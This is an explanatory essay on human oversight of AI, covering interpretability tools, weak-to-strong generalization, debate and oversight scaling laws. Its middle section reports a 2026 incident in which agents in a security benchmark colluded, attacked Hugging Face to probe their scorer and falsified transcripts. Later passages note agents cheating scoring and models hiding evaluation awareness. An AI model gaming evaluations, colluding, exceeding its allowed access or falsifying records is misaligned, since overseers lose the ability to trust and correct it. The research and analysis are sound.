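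People could also look for blind spots that the supervisors shared, while people still had that power. They could mix plans they knew to be harmful in with the real ones and count how often all the supervisors missed the same plan. This would reveal only faults that people could recognise themselves, and it would work only if the supervisors couldn't tell which plans were tests.

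## Humans as the experimenters: training, testing and inspecting AI systems

Anyone who mixes planted plans into an AI system's real work is running an experiment on it. The rat comparison reverses these roles, because the more intelligent party designs the maze. With present AI systems, people design the tests and, in a sense, the system being tested. They have a kind of access to it that no rat, ant or gorilla has had to a human. They choose what the system learns from, copy it, run it many times from the same starting point and examine the numbers inside it.

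### What the builders can do

Bostrom compared humans with gorillas, then pointed out that humans have an advantage because "we get to build the stuff." Gorillas had no say in what humans would want, and they lost forest to human demand for timber. People could in principle avoid this kind of conflict by giving a superintelligence goals that protect them. Whether this difference makes the gorilla comparison fail depends on how much choice builders really have over a system's goals.

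Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that AI developers have a great deal of access to the systems they train. She compared them with parents and pet owners, who can't observe most of what happens in the brain they are trying to influence. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. Scanners pick up only coarse signs of activity, such as blood flow, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. Parents therefore rely on example, reward and punishment, and some children do the opposite of what their parents say. A neural network, by contrast, is a program, and its developers can read and change every number in it.

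Training uses this access. Developers choose a measure of error, L, and calculate how it would change if they slightly changed each weight w, one of the numbers that determine the network's behaviour. They then move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Imagine a network with a single weight, which multiplies its input by w and starts at w = 1. Given the input 2, it should output 6, so the error, (2w − 6)², is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so with η = 0.05 the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. The same kind of procedure trains large models with billions of weights, and it works even if nobody knows what any individual weight does.

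Belrose thinks a system could almost never trick this procedure, because the calculation takes account of everything that happens inside the network. A secret plan to kill people wouldn't help the network give better answers, so training should tend to replace it with something useful. She and Quintin Pope later developed the argument in "AI is easy to control", where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes another point from the essay, that developers can reset a system's memory after each experiment, which psychologists can't do with people. Resetting makes the results reproducible and stops the system from adapting to what the developers do.

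### Access without understanding

Nate Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, replied that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there". Programmers write a word processor line by line, so when it malfunctions they can usually find the line responsible. A language model's weights are billions of unlabelled numbers produced by training, and developers have to work out afterwards what they do.

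Suppose a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt. Byrnes thinks it might take decades of work to give a satisfying explanation of why it doesn't answer "banana". If an aeroplane reliably pitched to the left in low air pressure, its designers could find out why much sooner. One commenter on his essay expected researchers to be able to answer such questions about language models within a decade, but hardly anyone in the field claims that they can do so routinely now. When the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the problem, researchers who work on it at the leading AI companies rejected the claim, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*

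Pope answered that Soares had missed the point. His and Belrose's argument was about how well developers can adjust a system, and he said it would hold even if the developers had no idea how the system worked inside. The network with one weight shows that he is partly right that people can have control without understanding, because the procedure reduced the error without anyone interpreting the weight.

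But it reduces only the error that developers measure. In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, the researcher Sam Marks agreed that access gives developers several advantages, but worried that a system might learn to want its overseers to press a thumbs-up button instead of wanting to please them. Both aims would earn the same score in training, as with the chatbot that may want to help or only to win approval. Developers could read every weight and still not know which aim they had produced, unless they knew what to look for.

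The argument about the secret murder plot has a similar gap. Training should remove a plot that merely takes up space in the network. It is much less likely to remove a hidden goal that makes the system behave well, like the goals of Cotra's Schemers, who behave well until the job is permanent.

Marks also expected that some kinds of deception might appear suddenly. Training can reward a system for tricking its overseers only once it is clever enough to succeed, because failed attempts score badly. Experiments on a less capable version could therefore make the method look safe.

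Byrnes raised a separate concern that future systems may keep learning while people use them, as brains do. A system that had read the morning newspaper would then differ from the one developers tested the day before. Belrose replied that developers could include this kind of learning in their experiments, and could also interrupt a system's reasoning or return it to an earlier state. That seems a good answer as long as somebody notices when to interrupt or restore the system and is still able to.

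She and Pope expected the advantage to last, because each generation of controllable AI systems could help people control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, thought this argument would hold if each generation could make sure the next had the right goals, but not if people had only enough safeguards to stop each new system from causing a catastrophe. In that case, all the systems smarter than humans might share a concealed aim and act on it once they were doing work that people couldn't check.

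Soares was more worried about the order of discoveries. He agreed that people could probably work out what happens inside AI systems, given time, but he expected developers to learn from that knowledge how to build more capable systems before they learned how to build safe ones.

### Four ways a good test result can mislead

Car makers test cars by crashing them into walls, which gives them a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real crash. In his Cold Takes post on measuring AI safety, Holden Karnofsky wishes that testing AI were like this and gives four reasons why it may not be, each with its own comparison.

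The cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while many of his rivals failed drug tests. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had used drugs throughout his career and hidden it extremely well. Karnofsky imagines developers who change how they train a system and then find fewer cases of deception. The system may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it.

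Counting the deceptive answers that testers find can't show whether the change made the system less deceptive or made its deception harder to spot. Suppose testers find 20 deceptive answers in every 1,000 before the change and 5 afterwards. If they catch half of all deceptive answers both times, the true number has fallen from 40 to 10. But if they catch only one in ten after the change, the true number has risen from 40 to 50. Investigators built much of their case against Armstrong on the testimony of former teammates, and overseers of AI may similarly need evidence from outside the test.

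Karnofsky thinks a system that is merely good at judging when people would catch it could still be useful if people audit its work often enough. But the King Lear problem of having to judge loyalty before handing over power would remain. Unlike Armstrong, a system might break no rules during the test and have nothing to hide except what it would do later.

In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company because people tested the cars on real roads and could understand the device that switched the controls. For an AI system, the equivalent of the road test would be a real chance to take over. Inspecting the system's internals is therefore the more promising approach, but it requires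 people to understand what they find there.

Developers could also build a simulation in which a system seems to have a chance to disempower people, and train it not to take it. Soares doubts this would get them very far, because a capable system would have many ways to tell a real opportunity from a fake one. He may be right about a superintelligence, but a simulation could still expose a less capable system that didn't notice the difference.

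Karnofsky's third comparison is with doctors who want to learn about human medicine but can study only laboratory mice. The mice represent AI systems that are too simple for what researchers want to learn. When he wrote, few AI systems seemed to deceive and manipulate their supervisors, so researchers could hardly study how to prevent it. He expected this problem to be temporary and wanted researchers to deliberately train some systems to be deceptive while the danger was small. Researchers have since done this, and in 2026 they also had a large real incident to study. Drawing conclusions about superintelligence from these weaker systems is still a problem.

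Karnofsky admits that his last comparison, with first contact with extraterrestrials, "barely feels like an analogy". A superintelligence might coordinate so well with other AI systems that nobody could use one to supervise another, or rearrange its own network to mislead anyone inspecting it. It might also reason with useful concepts that people couldn't learn in centuries. He has no strong view on how likely this is. Nobody has met extraterrestrials, so there is no known case whose causes we could study, and the comparison adds little beyond saying that we don't know what to expect. Soares's example of Newton's mechanics is more informative. The theory had an enormous amount of evidence behind it but still made wrong predictions at very high energies. A theory of AI that passes every test on present systems could likewise fail on a much more capable one.

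### When the subject studies the experiment

The Volkswagen engines responded to a test without understanding it, but AI systems can read the instructions and reason about what the tester wants, as Orne's volunteers did. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a system's recognition that it is being tested.

Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, wrote that signs of situational awareness had "jumped" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, the company he co-founded. Situational awareness is broader than evaluation awareness and covers whatever a system can work out about its own circumstances. Clark added that the model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. Remarks like these show that a system can form the thought that someone is testing it, but not whether the thought changes what it does, since an honest person may also notice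 a test and carry on as before. To find out, researchers need to compare the system's behavior with and without the thought.

An incident in July 2026 showed how far AI systems may go to find out about a test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of security exercises. In each exercise, an AI agent (a system that can take a series of actions by itself) has to break into a program through a specific weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

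OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, or records of what each agent did. The transcripts included chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts.

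Several pieces of evidence support this conclusion. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours of starting to communicate, days before the attack, so stealing answers would have gained them little. They didn't submit these answers because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had used the wrong method. A large share of the exercises were impossible by mistake, and many agents were confident that theirs was one of them, so a legitimate solution would have been no use to them either. Most of their messages before the attack were about ways to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of these attempts. In their written reasoning, they said they hoped to find records at Hugging Face that would reveal how the scorer worked.

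Each of these observations is more likely if the agents' goal was to learn about the scorer than if it was to get the answers. Russell's chicken had no such evidence favoring one motive over another when it counted its breakfasts. The agents' activity also fell once the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer, but this is weaker evidence because many of their runs ended at about the same time.

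The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had never set up the check they feared, and their answers would have passed. The attack would therefore have seemed pointless to someone who tried to infer the motive from what would actually have helped the agents. Wijk and colleagues could make sense of it only because they knew what the agents believed. An observer who knows a system's actions but not its beliefs can easily attribute the wrong goal to it.

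The motive also describes the joint project better than it describes every individual agent. Agents that joined in typically recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but reasoned that it would help the group, and they were generally inclined to help one another. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own exercise, though not always as a sacrifice, since some of them thought they had already seen too much to pass and had nothing to lose. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents' training had rewarded cooperation in certain cases, a possible explanation that the investigation did not cover.

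### How good the evidence was

The investigators had the kind of access that Belrose described, but they could not use all of it because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and nobody could run it again. With a sealed copy, they could have told some agents that the scorer checked only the answer, then watched whether those agents lost interest in the scorer. There were good safety reasons for deactivating the model, and experimenters can benefit from repeating an experiment only when someone judges it safe to do so.

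The incident also shows that resetting a system's memory does not always stop it from adapting. Some agents tried to trigger a reset that would have wiped their own recent memory but not the messages they had left for one another. A psychologist has the same problem when volunteers who have finished an experiment tell their friends about it.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. Its analysis contained mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and was often biased towards the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to someone else's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they might not have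 noticed if the model had lied to them. They spot-checked its work where they could, which makes a large mistake about the main motive less likely, but they rightly describe their findings as less certain than those from a simpler incident.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified the record, making it look as though it had taken one action when it had taken another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials. They thought more ambitious tampering would probably have left signs, but they couldn't rule it out.

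The agents showed no similar interest in disguising their chains of thought, even though a scorer with full access to the transcripts could have read those too. One agent wondered whether anyone recorded its thoughts. The investigators suggest that the agents may never have learned to worry about who was reading their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to train models on them. If so, the reasoning was informative partly because nobody had rewarded the models for making it look good. A developer who penalised suspicious reasoning might see less of it but, as in Armstrong's case, not know whether the behaviour had improved too.

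### Reading what a model does not write

A chain of thought leaves out anything a model computes but doesn't write down. Interpretability researchers try to fill this gap by studying the model's internal computations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalls that for decades most people thought this kind of research was impossible, and he considers it a task of "overriding importance".

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a new tool for inspecting models. They used it to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the small part of a person's brain activity that the person can describe, which includes a plan to go shopping but not the constant adjustments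 that keep the body upright. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h, for each piece of text. The researchers measured how a small change in this list at layer ℓ affects the list at the final layer, both for the same piece of text and for later ones. They averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

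J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position where the change occurs and t′ is the position where they measure its effect. Multiplying a new list h_ℓ by J_ℓ gives an estimate of its usual effect on the final layer. The model already has a step that converts final-layer numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary, so the researchers applied that step to the estimate:

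word scores = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

W is the model's own table for converting numbers into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are those the internal state tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many texts matters because a single text would mix up the model's general readiness to say a word with how it was using the concept at that moment.

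When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted to five. The tool picked up "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which the model wrote. In safety tests, the tool picked up words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" when the model's answers didn't mention them.

It also sometimes picked up "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test without writing so. The researchers then removed these representations from the model's internal state, which could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Clark's remark lacks this comparison of the model's behaviour with and without the recognition. The comparison is good evidence that some good test results depended on the model treating the situation as unreal, but it doesn't show how often this happens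 or that the model would behave as badly in a real situation.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the tool on two models that people had deliberately trained to misbehave, so they could check its findings against known answers, much as Karnofsky had wanted. One tended to write malicious code, and the tool found the words "secretly" and "trick". The other catered to the biases of the systems that scored it, and the tool found "reward" and "bias". These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew how each model misbehaved. If an overseer saw "trick" in an unfamiliar model, the word might reflect a plan to deceive her or a suspicion that someone else was attempting a trick.

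The same research also offers a way to change a model's behaviour. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readings. Removing the new representations undid most of the improvement, so they had helped to produce it. But an overseer who found "honest" inside that model should remember that developers had trained it to be ready to say such things.

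The tool's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and its basic form finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. The tool also doesn't read most of what a model computes. When researchers suppressed the part it does read, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. An elaborate scheme would therefore probably leave traces that the tool could detect, but a simple bad habit might not.

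A list of words also describes some goals better than others. If approval is one of a system's unstated goals, the word "approval" could appear in the readings. If the system had one of the concepts that Karnofsky thinks people couldn't learn even in centuries, no word would exist for it, and the overseer would see at most a few familiar words close in meaning.

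## Experiments in which weaker overseers judge stronger systems

An overseer who can't read a system's goal from its internal computations can still judge the work it produces. Nobody can yet test how well people would judge a superintelligence's work, so researchers have a small language model or a person without specialist knowledge judge the work of a more capable model instead. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often the weaker judge finds them.

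Applying these experiments to superintelligence is also an argument by analogy, but researchers can run the experiments and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with Conitzer's ants. A result carries over only if whatever made oversight succeed in the experiment would also work across a much larger capability gap.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes an early experiment in which people worked on difficult tasks and could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. Scalable oversight methods let people supervise systems whose work they can't judge unaided, and chatting with the assistant was about the simplest method possible. The people did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. People can therefore benefit from a helper they don't fully trust, at least when its mistakes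 aren't deliberate.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small model in place of a human overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones, to see how far it would surpass the small model. To measure what the larger model could do, they also trained a copy of it on the correct answers and called this copy's score the strong ceiling.

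They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, then:

PGR = (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5

The student has recovered half the gap. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that gets 55% right scores −0.25.

Burns and colleagues reasoned that a large student model could do better than the labels it learned from because it already knows a great deal from its earlier training, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. In the same way, a native French speaker who saw a tourist's attempts to sort good French sentences from bad ones could work out what the tourist was trying to do, and then do it better.

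The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took roughly ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. On 22 sets of language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was only a little weaker, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. That result is the most worrying for oversight because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

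Burns and colleagues also improved the results by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when its teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. A chain of models, each teaching one slightly larger than itself, helped in chess but made little difference on language tasks and none in predicting people's preferences.

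"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes two ways in which its experiment may be too easy. The large models had learned little about how small models go wrong, whereas a superintelligence would know a lot about human mistakes and might learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the true one. The models were also trained on huge amounts of human writing, so they had already seen human-level answers to tasks like these, while a future system would have no superhuman answers to train on.

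The student also had no reason to hold back. One of Cotra's Schemers could achieve a PGR of 1 and then behave differently once it had the job. People also couldn't calculate a superintelligence's PGR on a task they can't mark, because calculating the ceiling requires correct answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies this as a general problem with scalable oversight, because people struggle to tell whether it worked on the tasks that need it.

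### Later teachers and students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) later extended the experiment from single answers to interactive tasks that take many steps. Students again beat their teachers, and they sometimes beat the ceiling model too with a method that searched for the best combinations of the teacher's moves. PGR can exceed 1 because the ceiling is only what one way of training on good examples achieved.

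Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that a strong student often does worse than its weak teacher on examples unlike those the teacher learned from. They got better results by using several weak teachers and learning which to rely on, which beat other methods by more than 30% on unfamiliar examples. The failure is still serious for oversight, because a superintelligence would probably put its overseers in unfamiliar situations all the time.

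A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the teacher needs to be accurate on new examples and well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The student also shouldn't train on the teacher's labels for too long, or it will learn the teacher's mistakes as well. *Trust Functions* (2026) addresses these mistakes with a method that learns when to trust the teacher, and reports closing nearly all of the gap.

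Anthropic gave the whole research problem to AI agents in 2026. Two of its researchers had spent a week on the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined total of about 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents also found ways to cheat the scoring that Anthropic had not anticipated. According to The Decoder, the improvement disappeared in production. The student was a small model, about eight times the size of its teacher, so even a lasting improvement would have covered only a modest gap.

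### Debate

Debate is meant to help a weak judge by having two strong systems argue for opposing answers. Each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may be able to choose between the answers without solving the problem herself.

Suppose two systems disagree about the total of a bank statement with 1,024 entries, and the judge has time to check only one entry. She asks the first system for the totals of the top and bottom halves, confirms that they add up to its answer, and asks the second system which half is wrong. She then repeats this with the disputed half. After ten rounds, only one entry is in dispute, and she can look it up. If the first system's answer was wrong, the second system, if honest, can always lead her to an error.

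Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, proved a much more general version of this. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they showed that with perfect play, a judge with limited computing time could settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but that may take an enormous amount of time. Real systems don't play perfectly, and many arguments can't be split into parts as easily as a bank statement. A dishonest debater could make an argument so tangled that its honest opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it.

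Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't see (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. According to later summaries of this research, the advantage shrinks when judges can also read the passage. Part of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting evidence that the judges lacked, which is easier than helping judges with reasoning they can't follow.

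Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and images. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for a single answer and the judge can ask it questions. Debate did better than consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. This is a weak baseline, because a judge who believed everything such a consultant said would be right only half the time. When debaters had no information that was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

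*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) helps explain the mixed results. In the study, one model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised or endorsed the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two.

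The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. When it didn't help, judges tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them, and checked less than they had without a critic. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critique. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that debate still relies on something the judge can verify, like the single entry in the bank statement.

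People may benefit more from debate than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between true and false statements about unfamiliar technologies. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers had about half of the judges start with a mistaken view of the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while a single consultant made no significant difference.

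The improvement is evidence for debate, but a judge guessing at random would have scored 50%. A weighted vote among several human judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

Results for AI judges were inconsistent. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. In panels of identical AI judges, judges that started in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, which gives some support to the mixed supervisors in Alice's story.

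Developers would eventually want to use debate to train systems as well as to check them, and the evidence on this is recent. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite another experiment in which debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

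### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Most of these experiments compare a few pairs of models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the success of oversight depends on the capability gap between overseer and system. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to detect or stop misbehaviour, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get away with it.

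Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. A model with a 400-point lead should win about ten comparisons in eleven. They also rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini in each game. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise steadily with general ability, and finally level off, as it does once two players have mastered noughts and crosses.

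They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next Guard if oversight succeeds. Every step has to work, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. For a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they estimated:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the secret killer by discussion | 13.5% |
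| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate of 51.7% means the debate gave the judge almost no help, since a judge who guessed would succeed half the time. The rate is far higher than in the other games, but guessing hardly ever works in those. The estimates generally fall as the gap grows, and the one for debate settles at about 50%.

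An invented game shows why a chain helps and why it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the rules favour the Guard by 300 points, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. A Guard that faces a Houdini 400 points above it is effectively 100 points behind, so the Elo formula gives it a 36% chance. If a model halfway between them serves as an intermediate step, each Guard is effectively 100 points ahead and has a 64% chance:

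0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41

Adding a third step lowers the chance of success to 38%, because the chain can fail at one more point. If the total gap doubles to 800 points, the best chain has four steps and succeeds 17% of the time.

The estimates in the table shouldn't be read as the odds of controlling a superintelligence, because they extend straight lines fitted to today's models and the games are simple. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis were better at producing a fault that worked but no better at hiding it. A 400-point gap is small compared with the 2,000 points between a club chess player and an engine, let alone the gap between a person and an ant. The researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave. This is a better test than having no opponent, but the Houdinis may not resemble a system with its own reason to escape.

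### When checking is easier than producing

Scalable oversight often relies on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone told that the answer is 83 and 97 can confirm it in a few seconds. The person checking the answer can be much less skilled than the person who found it.

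Checking is easiest when everyone agrees in advance what counts as success and a short procedure can test for it. An error is also easy to confirm if a critic can produce a single counterexample, such as an input that makes a program crash. This is probably one reason critics helped so much with code and logic problems.

Showing that nothing is wrong is much harder. A program may pass a thousand tests and still contain a backdoor that one particular input triggers, as in Engels and colleagues' game. Burns and colleagues imagine a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could reliably declare safe to run. Other tasks have no agreed test, or have one whose result arrives too late. For example, a flood would test a city's flood defences, but the city wants to know beforehand whether they will hold.

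Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models produced answers that were harder to criticise but also became better critics. Whether oversight becomes more or less effective as models improve may therefore depend on which of these changes faster for a given task.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics is the clearest case in which weaker overseers can reliably check a much stronger system. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI grouped the results into 372 families of related work.

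Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. The check works the same way whether a student or a superintelligence wrote the proof. It also doesn't require trusting the author's motives, since a deceptive author would still have to supply steps that follow from one another.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians have to look for such mistakes themselves in results without a Lean version, which can take months or years for major results.

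A mathematician who knows only that Lean accepted a proof knows the theorem is true, but may not know why. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) describes checking a proof and understanding its ideas as separate stages of scientific work. Someone who understands the proof can explain it, use its method on another problem, and say which assumptions matter. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release said people would still need time to understand the work and fit it into existing knowledge. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops to help with this.

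Oversight can therefore work without understanding, provided that the overseer can state exactly what she wants. This condition matters even in mathematics. If someone translating a problem into Lean writes "for some number" instead of "for every number", Lean may accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A person therefore has to read the translated statement, but not the proof.

Engineers could use the same approach to prove that a small program never sends data outside a company's network. Extending it to an AI system's goals would be much harder, because nobody knows how to write "does not manipulate anyone" in a form a computer could check, and people might not agree on whether a given conversation is manipulative.

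### Persuading the overseer

When no proof is available, an overseer often has to listen to arguments, and AI systems are now very good at making them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI system or a human who argued for it.

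The AI systems moved people's opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. To find humans who could match them, the researchers then held a tournament to select the most persuasive members of the public and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The AI systems still beat the tournament winners by 5.6 points and the debaters by 4.6. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

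The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims tended to be more persuasive.

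True claims were no more persuasive than false ones. People were hardly more likely to think a partner had made things up when a larger share of its claims was inaccurate. An overseer might therefore gain little from relying on her impression of an AI system's honesty.

The systems also changed what people did. Hackenburg and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 against professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and gave each listener £1 to keep or donate. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

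These results don't show that an AI system could talk an expert overseer into approving something dangerous. The listeners were members of the public who had volunteered for a survey, and nobody had asked them to look for deception. They were also forming opinions on policy, where there was often no right answer to check. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a false argument may only need to persuade an overseer until they approve a new system's release.

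Limiting the length of an AI system's arguments would be a sensible precaution, and Carro and colleagues' debates had a 100-word limit. But an honest system might need more words than that to explain a real danger, and even with the limit, the overseer would still face a system about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes evidence that stronger AI consultants make judges less accurate, because judges agree with them more often whether or not the consultants are right. In a debate, an equally persuasive system argues the other side, which might cancel this effect. Debate might fail to cancel it if one side's errors are easier to believe, or if the two systems cooperate to mislead the judge.

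### AI systems that do alignment research

If human overseers can't keep up with more capable AI systems, developers may ask AI systems to do the research needed to make later systems safe. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Teams of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried them and compared results.

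The score for each method depended on three to five safety tests, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. Suppose a method closes 80% of the distance to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third. The ordinary average would be about 53%, but the researchers used the geometric mean:

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0)^(1/3) = 0

This made it hard for agents to succeed by specialising in one test. The researchers kept another test secret and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

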